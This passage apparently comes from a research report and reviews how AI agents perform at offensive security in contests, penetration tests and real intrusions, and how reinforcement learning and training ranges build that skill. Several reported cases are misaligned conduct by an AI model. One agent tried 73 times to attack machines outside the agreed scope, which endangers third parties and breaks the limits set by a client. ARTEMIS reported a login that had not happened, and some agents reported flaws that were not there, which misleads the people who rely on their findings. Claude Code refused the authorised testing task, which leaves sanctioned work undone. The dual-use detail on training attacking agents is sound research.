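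Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark is a contest for companies' own security teams, so its players are closer to the professionals an agent would have to match. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 contest had an account for an agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have helped those teams rank higher, or strong teams may have adopted agents sooner. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the teams that most needed help mostly didn't bring an agent. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2 percent of the recovered strings, but this probably understates AI's contribution because it excludes answers that people found using AI and submitted themselves.

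### Agents that competed alone

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of agent software and Claude model on the 17 new challenges of a live university contest. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in model fees, with up to three attempts at each challenge. The human competitors were mostly undergraduates, many of whom had an AI assistant.

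The same agent's developers later gave it brief guidance on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them, which would have put it first. On one of these, it had originally used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a computer without one. A person told it to read the program's code instead.

Agents did much worse against stronger opponents in 2025. Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest between technology companies, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in a contest where experts compete for a place at the DEF CON hacking competition.

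Models have improved a lot since then, and results from 2025 can already be out of date. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half the participants could use leading 2025 models as chatbots, but nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although a person had to step in when a process hung. The human participants were novices and technically skilled users, so this again isn't a comparison with professionals.

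### Puzzles, penetration tests and intrusions

Even if an agent beat the best human team in a contest, it might still be unable to do the work of a penetration tester or a criminal hacker.

| | Contest puzzle | Penetration test | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recover a hidden string | Find and document the flaws that matter to the client | Steal data, extort money or cause damage |
| Sign of success | An automatic check accepts the string | Evidence that the tester must judge | Access or data that the attacker can use |
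| Cost of a mistake | Usually a little time | The client's time and trust, or a broken service | Possibly an alarm |
| Limits | The puzzle itself | Only systems the client has approved | Whatever the attacker wants to avoid |

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that penetration testing requires judgement that puzzles don't test. A penetration tester has to choose which leads to follow, decide when the evidence is good enough to report, and stay within the approved systems. Contest scores overstate how well agents judge evidence, because the scoring system simply rejects wrong answers. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which tested models from the second half of 2025, agents without a clear sign of success tended to report flaws that weren't there.

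A penetration tester who tries every way into a system can report more weaknesses, but an intruder may need only one way in, and trying them all makes getting caught more likely. Contests and most penetration tests do not measure the stealth that a spy needs.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison with professionals. It used a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while staff and students were using it. Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They also ran several existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, up to eight of which worked at once, and a separate module checks findings before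 submission. Lin and colleagues counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work.

A finding's score combined how serious the flaw was with how hard it was to find and exploit. The table leaves out some entrants.

| Entrant | Place | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2nd | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3rd | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
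| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7th | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13th | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it came second or third whether judged by the number of valid findings, their seriousness or their technical difficulty. The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex, and none when it ran in an older agent called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task.

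The professionals were much more reliable than ARTEMIS. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid, while the two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with anything that needed a graphical display. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a web interface, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems with it and moved on. But ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that every professional missed. Their browsers wouldn't load the server's outdated page, and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at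 least once, so its main weakness was in knowing where to look.

The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour to run, a figure often used in cost comparisons. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what the average American penetration tester earns. A client pays a testing firm more than the tester's salary, so an agent could still be cheaper. But the $59 covers only model fees, not the time a member of the research team spent watching the agents at all times or the time somebody spent sorting out the invalid findings.

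Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once and only ten professionals took part, so the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks. Lin and colleagues noticed that the best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a flaw once they had found it, so a longer test might have favoured them.

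### A repeat with a 2026 model

In the closest repeat in 2026, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only one section was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the same AI set-up once by itself.

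| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reported a flaw on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tried to test something off limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The agent scored higher than the average person in either group but never got past the outer section. It found many flaws there, and each one added to its score. Three unaided people reached the internal machines, and a client who wanted to know whether an attacker could do so would have learned more from them. One run isn't enough to tell how often the agent would fail. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

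Half of the people without AI scored 13 or less, so beating their average was not very hard, but one of them had the highest score in the experiment. The results at NeuroGrid were similar: AI-augmented teams had a large advantage over the typical human team, but the best human team beat every AI-augmented team.

Evidence from stronger models lacks measured human performance for comparison. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 that made 31 confirmed findings for $112 on a practice network with deliberate flaws. It estimates that a junior tester would cost $1,200 to $2,400 to cover the same network, but no tester took part.

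### Losing track between stages

Yu and colleagues' agent failed to get from one part of a network to the next, as agents often do. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents handle single stages of an attack fairly well but lose track of passwords, login sessions and routes between machines when they move between stages. An agent may try a password that no longer works, or record it under the wrong machine. Agents also take plausible output as proof that an action succeeded, as ARTEMIS did at the login page.

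The review cites a benchmark, PentestEval, in which only 31 percent of attempts succeeded from start to finish. That number alone is weak evidence of lost information. An agent that got through each of seven stages 85 percent of the time would do about as badly without forgetting anything, because

$$0.85^7 \approx 0.32.$$

The reviewers' reading of individual failures is better evidence. They traced most failures to move between machines to an outdated picture of the network.

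Better software around the model can help a lot in the laboratory. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best alternative did so in three. But when Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university's network, it stalled during initial reconnaissance and found nothing. They attributed the failure to its rigid task plan.

Whether the weakness persists depends on the model. The reviewed studies date from 2025 and 2026. Markovic doesn't say which models they tested, but those published in 2025 can only have used models that are now far behind. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described the same problem, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. In *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), GPT-5.5 used a password from one machine to break into the next but didn't take over the whole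 network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* found that one of 18 models could carry out a complete intrusion, while four others gained full control of the network's accounts.

The Astra models then solved Zero Energy in every completed run, which would have been unlikely if they had kept losing track of the attack. This weakness therefore seems to be fading in the strongest models, though the evidence comes from only one network. It probably still affects most of the cheaper models that people use.

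### What testing firms allow

Testing firms use AI widely but rarely let it act alone. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by CREST, an industry body, of 26 firms that imitate specific attackers for clients such as banks. Of these firms, 81 percent use AI for more than experiments, most often to help write reports. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy lets AI carry out testing by itself, but one commercial firm does.

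This evidence is more about whether firms would permit agents to run tests than about how skilled the agents are. About two thirds of the firms ranked control over the scope of a test among their top three risks, and Yu and colleagues' results support that concern. Their agent tried 73 times to attack machines outside the agreed scope, which may damage a stranger's systems or break the law. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the approved network, but they had someone ready to stop any that tried. Better models may not change the firms' minds quickly. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 85 percent would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work.

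### AI-assisted attacks in the field

Criminals don't need a client's approval. No rise in attacks was visible by late September, but two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers use freely available agent software, originally meant for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

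The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that their agents used tools any typical attacker could get. Attackers with agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. Agents search everything, so they can find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter.

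PentAGI, another of the programs the NCSC named, shows why a tool can be more useful to a criminal than to a professional tester. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compared several testing agents and found that PentAGI scored highest for the severity of the flaws it found but also produced the most false positives. A testing firm would have to check the findings for false positives before sending a report, while a criminal can let the agent try them all and keep whatever works.

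More capable attackers seem to be solving the problem of moving between the stages of an attack. Anthropic finds that the most dangerous users of its models stand out by building software that links these stages with little human input. A state-sponsored group used Claude Code in this way in an espionage operation against targets around the world, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025.

These reports can't show how agents compare with the best human intruders, because investigators only see attacks that somebody notices, and noisy agents running cheap models are the easiest to notice. Break-ins by a skilled spy, or by an agent that was equally quiet, would probably be missing from the NCSC's figures.

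## How much of the progress is owed to reinforcement learning

The agents that solved Zero Energy were language models, and so was the one that beat nine of ten professionals on a university network. Unlike gym-trained agents, they were trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about computer security, before any reinforcement learning began. Unless reinforcement learning contributed much of their skill, their successes do not support the claim that it produces experts.

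In experiments with open models, reinforcement learning on security tasks clearly improves performance, but so does training models to copy recorded solutions. The leading companies publish too little to show how their own models became so good at attack. What they do publish suggests that a model can become good at finding flaws without deliberate security training, but may need such training to exploit them.

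### From reading to practice

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company trained two large models. The larger one, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has about a trillion parameters. In *pretraining*, it learned to predict what comes next in 30 trillion tokens of text, images and sound. A shorter round of similar training then focused on records of agents at work. After that, the model learned by *imitation* (supervised fine-tuning), training on worked solutions until it tended to produce similar steps itself.

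Reinforcement learning began only after that. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for the Pro model. Coding made up 68 percent of the tasks and security 4 percent.

The security tasks had a *verifiable reward*, which an automatic check computes. The model received a program and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. Complicated programs can often crash in dozens of ways, so the check accepted an input only if it caused the right type of crash in the right place. Xiaomi decided against using a language model as the judge because its verdict on the same input could change between runs.

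Some defensive tasks allow such checks too. *Minerva* (2026) describes training models to analyse reports about attackers. A program extracts the model's final answer and scores it between 0 and 1 against the known answer. Where the labels form a hierarchy, as attack techniques do, a partly correct answer can earn partial credit.

### Eight attempts at one puzzle

Like PPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Xiaomi used, needs an estimate of the usual return to compare results with. It gets this estimate by having the model attempt the same task several times. In the common form, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

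$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a capture-the-flag puzzle and recovers the hidden string once. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of

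$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65,$$

and each failure gets about −0.38. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt considerably more likely and those in each failed attempt slightly less likely. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would get only 0.38 and the one failure −2.65, so the rarer outcome always has the larger effect per attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. The same happens if all eight succeed. Xiaomi discards both kinds of group. For a model that solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

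$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is 99 percent when the success rate $p$ is 0.5 and 57 percent when $p$ is 0.1, but only 8 percent when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Most of the computing time spent on nearly impossible or nearly trivial tasks is therefore wasted. Xiaomi used 16 attempts per task, which raises the chance to about 15 percent when $p$ is 0.01 but doubles the computing time per task.

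A task that is too hard for a model to learn from at first can become useful later. A model that gets each step of a ten-step attack right half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand attempts, so it would learn from only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 80 percent, it completes the whole attack 11 percent of the time and can learn from 84 percent of groups. Imitation can also raise success on each step, which is one reason it usually comes before reinforcement learning.

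GRPO also has a weakness on long tasks because it gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. A successful attempt may include hours of pointless searching, and training reinforces the searching along with the step that worked. Xiaomi reduces the problem with separate penalties for errors such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

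### Open models trained on security tasks

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The company first trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate MiMo's solutions to coding, security and other tasks. It then trained a copy of the resulting model with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks of the kind described above.

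*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a model on cryptography puzzles. A program generated more than 5,000 of them, so the model could be tested on puzzles it had never seen.

Other researchers relied on imitation alone. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers had two open models attempt capture-the-flag puzzles in a working environment, kept 486 successful attempts at 274 puzzles, and trained smaller models on those attempts. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used no such environment. It turned contestants' written accounts of solved puzzles into imagined sessions of commands and responses, then trained models on those sessions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers trained the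 open model Qwen3-32B on 1,000 penetration-testing walkthroughs.

| Experiment | Training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6*, 9B model | Imitation of MiMo's solutions | 5.7 | 31.3 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, same model | Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Cryptography puzzles, at least one success in eight attempts | Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles | 35 | 88 |
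| CTF-Dojo, 32B model | Imitation of 486 checked solutions | 22.0 | 31.9 |
| Cyber-Zero, 32B model | Imitation of 9,464 imagined sessions | – | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B on AutoPenBench | Imitation of 1,000 walkthroughs | Less than half the later score | 72.7 |

All scores are percentages, but only CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero used the same test. Xiaomi's experiment is the most informative because the same model went through both imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation added 25.6 points and reinforcement learning another 15.7, which tied for the largest gain from reinforcement learning in the 11 tests Xiaomi reports. But the small model imitated solutions from MiMo, which probably owed some of its own skill to reinforcement learning, so imitation may deserve less of the credit than it appears to from the table. However, Xiaomi didn't test whether more imitation would have raised the score just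 as much.

Xiaomi drew its test tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks, so the gain of 15.7 points is weak evidence about other security work. The cryptography result has the same limitation, because the unseen puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. *Pentest-R1* (2025) combines training on expert walkthroughs with practice in an interactive environment, which is closer to a penetration tester's work. But it applies reinforcement learning in both stages, so it doesn't cleanly compare reinforcement learning with imitation either.

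Imitating just 486 solutions from CTF-Dojo raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on puzzles for high-school students from 65.9 to 83.5 percent, though it still solved only 10.4 and 17.5 percent of two harder sets. Cyber-Zero's model, also trained by imitation, did slightly better overall without any working puzzles to practise on, but it needed almost 20 times as many examples. A working environment therefore seems to make each training example more useful, even without reinforcement learning.

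Xiaomi's large models improved much more than the small one. On Xiaomi's internal security test, the previous Pro model scored 0 and the new one scored 80.2. On CyberGym, a public test in which models reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 40 to 94. But the two models differed in more than their reinforcement learning, so these figures don't isolate its contribution.

Xiaomi's two new models provide better evidence on whether trained skills transfer to other tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has fewer than a third as many parameters as Pro but went through similar reinforcement learning. On CyberGym, whose tasks closely resemble the training tasks, Flash scored 95.1 and Pro 94. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack, Flash scored 6 and Pro 17.8. Reinforcement learning apparently brought both models to about the same level on the trained skill, while performance on the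 less familiar task seemed to depend more on the underlying model.

### What the companies say about their own models

Anthropic has been the most specific about where its models' security skill comes from. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a general model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", whose security skill probably reflects "general capability gains rather than targeted training". In its announcement, as quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on such tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially on them. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the security skill of Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

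According to ITPro, the company had gone further with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities. Companies would hardly need to do this if those capabilities appeared only after deliberate training.

Opus 5 comes close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remains substantially behind at exploiting them. Anthropic had earlier reported a large lead for Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8 in exploit development, and later found that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every security test. Greater general ability doesn't easily explain Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5, because Opus 5 matches or beats it on some general tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls Opus 5 the new state of the art on tests of coding and office work but places it behind Mythos 5 on security.

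Two news articles, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *Behold Mythos!*, report that Anthropic has not disclosed either model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, so it is unclear why Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws. The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 practised this and Opus 5 didn't, but Mythos 5 could also be better simply because it is a larger model, as MiMo Pro is better than Flash.

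OpenAI's statements suggest that both general improvements and specific training contribute to its models' cyber skills. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, it said that general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity", VentureBeat reported. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI trained the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify software vulnerabilities.

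That training had little visible effect on the model's best performance. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the two versions performed equally well on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles when each got 12 attempts. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reliably exploit known types of flaw in web applications, the score rose from 87 to 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference amounts to about three runs and could be luck. The scores were also already high, which left little room for improvement.

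There is even less evidence on what reinforcement learning contributed to the models with the most impressive results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a complete attack. It also mentions large reinforcement learning runs, some of which OpenAI paused for safety reasons, but does not report whether those runs included security tasks or how much they improved the model's skill. The success on Zero Energy therefore does not show how much reinforcement learning contributes.

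### Practice at software work, or knowledge from text

This evidence may mean that ordinary software work already provides the rich environment Kunz and colleagues wanted. Fixing a bug means reading unfamiliar code, guessing why it misbehaves, running it, and trying again when the guess is wrong. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skills. Automatic tests can check the fix, so companies can give a model huge amounts of practice.

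Opus 5 is the best evidence for this view. In Xiaomi's comparison of models, it scored 22.1 on ExploitGym and 70 on ExploitBench, another test of exploitation, without deliberate security training. MiMo Pro, which had practised security tasks, scored 17.8 and 47.9. Opus 5 may be a stronger model in other ways, but its results show that a model can score respectably without such training. They are not evidence against reinforcement learning, because a model that hasn't practised security tasks may still have practised coding extensively.

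The rival explanation is that most of the progress comes from pretraining on text, which includes explanations of thousands of flaws, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the model to use that knowledge reliably. CTF-Dojo's gains fit this view well, because 486 solved puzzles seem too few to teach a model much about security from scratch. Lukáš and colleagues' experiment also fits, since a language model with no practice in the gym easily beat agents that had trained there for hundreds of thousands of episodes.

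*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose writer admits to having no inside information, suggests that most of Mythos Preview's improvement in security came from direct reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. It bases this on the model's scores, which rose most in security, somewhat less in coding and least elsewhere. It also argues that models have "a huge amount of excess capacity" which such training draws out. On this view, a model that is good at coding succeeds often enough early on for reinforcement learning on attacks to get started.

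The post predicts that open models will reach a similar level within about a year, given the right environments. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) offers some early support. It found that open-weight models took only months to match the autonomy of earlier closed systems at finding flaws and proving them real. But the closed systems had reached that level by October 2025, before Mythos Preview. The prediction also remains open because a model that works without human help may not find equally difficult flaws.

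To test whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens existing skill, researchers can give the untrained model more attempts. If it solves a task with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, often called pass@k, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the cryptography experiment, training raised the share of puzzles solved within eight attempts from 35 to 88 percent. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the success rate for a single attempt would have risen from about 5 to 23 percent, and the untrained model would also reach 88 percent with about 40 attempts. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, and the untrained model might never solve some of them, but a score over eight attempts can't show whether training added new skills or made existing ones more reliable. A search found no security study that compares trained and untrained models over enough attempts to settle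 this.

Making a model more reliable at techniques it already knows could still account for most of the practical value of reinforcement learning, because a long attack depends on every step succeeding. A model that practice has made reliable at each step becomes a dangerous attacker without learning any new techniques.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could learn more from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one part of the training at a time. They would start with several copies of one pretrained model and treat them differently:

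1. One copy gets only enough training to use its tools.
2. One imitates recorded solutions to security tasks.
3. One gets reinforcement learning on coding tasks alone.
4. One gets reinforcement learning on security tasks alone.
5. One gets reinforcement learning on a mixture of both.

The last four copies would need equal amounts of computing power, and the researchers would have to repeat each kind of training several times. They would then test all the copies on new kinds of security task, written after the model's pretraining cutoff, and allow hundreds of attempts at each.

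If general software work is a rich enough environment, the copy trained only on coding should do about as well as the one trained only on security. If most of the skill comes from text, the copy with minimal training should catch up with more attempts. The best result for the environment builders would be a security-trained copy that regularly solves tasks on which the minimally trained and imitation-trained copies fail hundreds of times in a row.

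Even this experiment would not fully show how much text contributes, because every copy would have been pretrained on the same material. A more direct test would remove writing about security from a small model's pretraining data and then give the model the same practice. If it still learned to find and exploit flaws, knowledge from security writing would be less important than it seems. The filtering would be difficult, since discussions of ordinary bugs also contain a lot of security knowledge.

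Xiaomi trained separate copies of its 9-billion-parameter model on coding and on security, but it reports each copy's scores only on the subject it was trained on. Running the coding copy on the security test would show how much of the 15.7-point gain comes from practice at software work in general. Xiaomi has released the starting model and training environments, so other researchers could repeat the training and run that test.

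## What a sufficient training environment would have to contain

Each of Xiaomi's security environments contains one program with a known flaw and a check for success. An agent can practise one part of an attacker's work there, but a company network also has many machines, users and an opponent. Oesch and colleagues want at least an emulated network that researchers can extend, enlarge and rerun to test whether trained agents would cope with a real one. They warn that a research group starting from scratch may spend a year or more on an environment that still isn't realistic enough for that test. Researchers have built most of the necessary parts separately, but a search found no environment that combines them.

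### Speed and realism

*CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) trained red agents entirely on emulated networks. The agent chose from real attack techniques, and a tool also used by human red teams ran them on virtual machines. On a network of four hosts, the average action took less than a second and an episode took about 30 seconds. On a network of nine hosts, some actions took two minutes, resetting the network took 40 seconds, and an episode took 20 to 30 minutes. Training took several hours to a few days.

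Both networks ran on a single laptop, so better hardware would shorten the delays. Some delay would remain, because when the red agent moves to another machine, its program there has to install itself and report back. Li and colleagues point out that real attackers face such delays too.

Suppose a cyber gym runs 1,000 steps a second and an emulated network takes 10 seconds per step. The 10-second figure is a little optimistic for CyGIL, where a later run took 35.5 hours to complete just over 8,000 steps, or about 16 seconds each including resets.

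| Training steps | One gym | One emulated network | Emulated copies needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5 minutes | 35 days | 35 |
| 2.5 million | 42 minutes | 289 days | 290 |
| 100 million | 28 hours | 32 years | 11,600 |

Kunz and colleagues used 300,000 training steps, which 100 emulated copies could finish in about 8 hours. A well-funded laboratory could manage that. Finishing a hundred million steps in about a day would take 11,600 copies, which for a nine-host network means more than 100,000 virtual machines. Even that is modest by the standards of games, since OpenAI Five at its peak used that much experience in about 35 updates. Adding copies also doesn't cut training time proportionally, because the policy improves only between batches, and doubling the batch size doesn't halve the number of updates needed.

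The slowness of real machines is less of a problem for language-model agents. They start with knowledge from text, so they need far fewer attempts. They also spend seconds composing each command, so a slow machine adds proportionally less time. Their developers can therefore let them practise on real software from the start.

### Simulators learned from logs

To reduce the delay, the CyGIL group builds its simulator from the emulated network's logs. For each observation $o$ and action $a$ in the logs, a program counts what the agent saw next:

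$$P(o' \mid o, a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ led from } o \text{ to } o'}{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ after seeing } o}$$

If an action worked in 15 of 20 recorded attempts from the same situation, it works 75 percent of the time in the simulator. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* reports that red agents trained in such a simulator learned the best attack in 6 to 26 minutes on average, depending on the algorithm, while training on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days.

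The logs have to cover the right ground, though. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator, presumably because random play seldom gets far into a network. Logs from a complete training session did, but that defeated the purpose, so the group alternated between the emulated network and the simulator:

1. An agent trained on the emulated network for 35.5 hours, until it had improved a good deal but was still far from the best attack.
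2. A program built a simulator from the logs in a few seconds, and a second agent trained there for 29 minutes.
3. That agent continued on the emulated network for about an hour, which added eight episodes to the logs.
4. In a simulator rebuilt from all the logs, a new agent found the best attack in 4 minutes.

The last agent repeated that attack in all 50 trials on the emulated network. The whole process took about 37 hours. It worked because an agent in a simulator can join the first half of one recorded attempt to the second half of another, and so find a better attack than any the earlier agents carried out.

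The logs contain only moves that someone tried. When an agent in the simulator does something new, CyGIL returns the most likely result, which for an attacker is usually that nothing happens. This is a fair guess for attackers, since most untried actions fail, but the researchers acknowledge that it isn't for defenders. Restoring a server or blocking a connection nearly always changes something. The 50 trials also used the same network that had supplied the logs. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* notes that the program that builds the simulator also works for new scenarios, but each one needs new logs.

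Another way to narrow the gap is to design the simulator and the emulated network together. Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, describes CAESAR, in which agents learn the same actions that commercial attack and defence tools carry out on real machines. Training this way was more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system, and the developers had recently succeeded for the first time in moving agents from simulation to emulation. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Cyberwheel also uses one network description for both simulation and emulation. CybORG was meant to do the same, but *NASimEmu* reports that CybORG's developers never published the emulator and had stopped work on it by 2023.

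### Many networks and many tasks

An agent trained on one network can fail when only the addresses change, so it needs to train on many. *NASimEmu* generates scenarios at random, varying the layout, the configuration and the number of hosts. For CAESAR, researchers had the language model GPT-4 write 80 network configurations with an average of 24 computers each. Miles reports that defensive agents protected unfamiliar networks better when they had trained on more networks.

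People can't produce networks at that rate. AISI's hardened range took five months to build, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). At that pace, a team would need 33 years to build 80 ranges. This overstates the time needed for practice networks, because they don't have to be secure and a configuration file takes much less work than a set of hardened machines. Still, experts can build only the final test and perhaps a few example networks, so software has to build the rest.

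Somebody also has to check the ranges that the software generates. The survey lists this as an open problem, since a range can be structurally correct and still contain little worth learning. For example, eighty networks generated by one language model could all reflect the same idea of what a company looks like.

For language-model agents, the equivalent of a new network is a new executable task, which consists of vulnerable software that runs and a check for whether the agent succeeded. Public catalogues, which list known flaws under numbers called CVEs, provide plenty of material for these tasks. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds the vulnerable software from a catalogue entry and writes the check. Its developers ran it on 841 entries. A success typically cost $2 and took 18 minutes, while failures averaged up to $4 and 35 minutes.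 If half of all attempts failed, each usable task would cost at most about $6, and 10,000 would cost at most about $60,000. *NICE* (2026) describes a similar system whose average attempt cost $0.73 and took about an hour.

These are small sums next to the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't specific to security, measured full costs of $2.90 to $11.80 per environment. It found that adding environments is the best way to scale up training data unless each one costs more than about $40. On those figures, developers should keep building security tasks as long as software can build them.

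The training tasks that software can build easily, however, are mostly small. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 real flaws. They handled flaws in a single software library well but consistently failed when a flaw needed several connected services and a login. Newer models may well do better. But a company network consists of connected services and logins, so the tasks that are easiest to build give agents the least practice at moving between machines, where many attacking agents lose track.

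The tasks also need to vary in difficulty, because under methods like GRPO a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. A *curriculum* orders tasks from easy to hard so that the agent usually has some it can solve part of the time. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using agents to make programming tasks harder by repeatedly adding requirements and dependencies between components. Models can also outgrow an environment. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, so a reward for success alone would teach it nothing more there.

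### Ordinary users

The only ordinary activity in CyGIL's nine-host network was light traffic from each machine to at least one other. This is acceptable for training a red (attacking) agent, which can learn to break in without the delays that traffic adds to its commands or the cover that a busy network provides.

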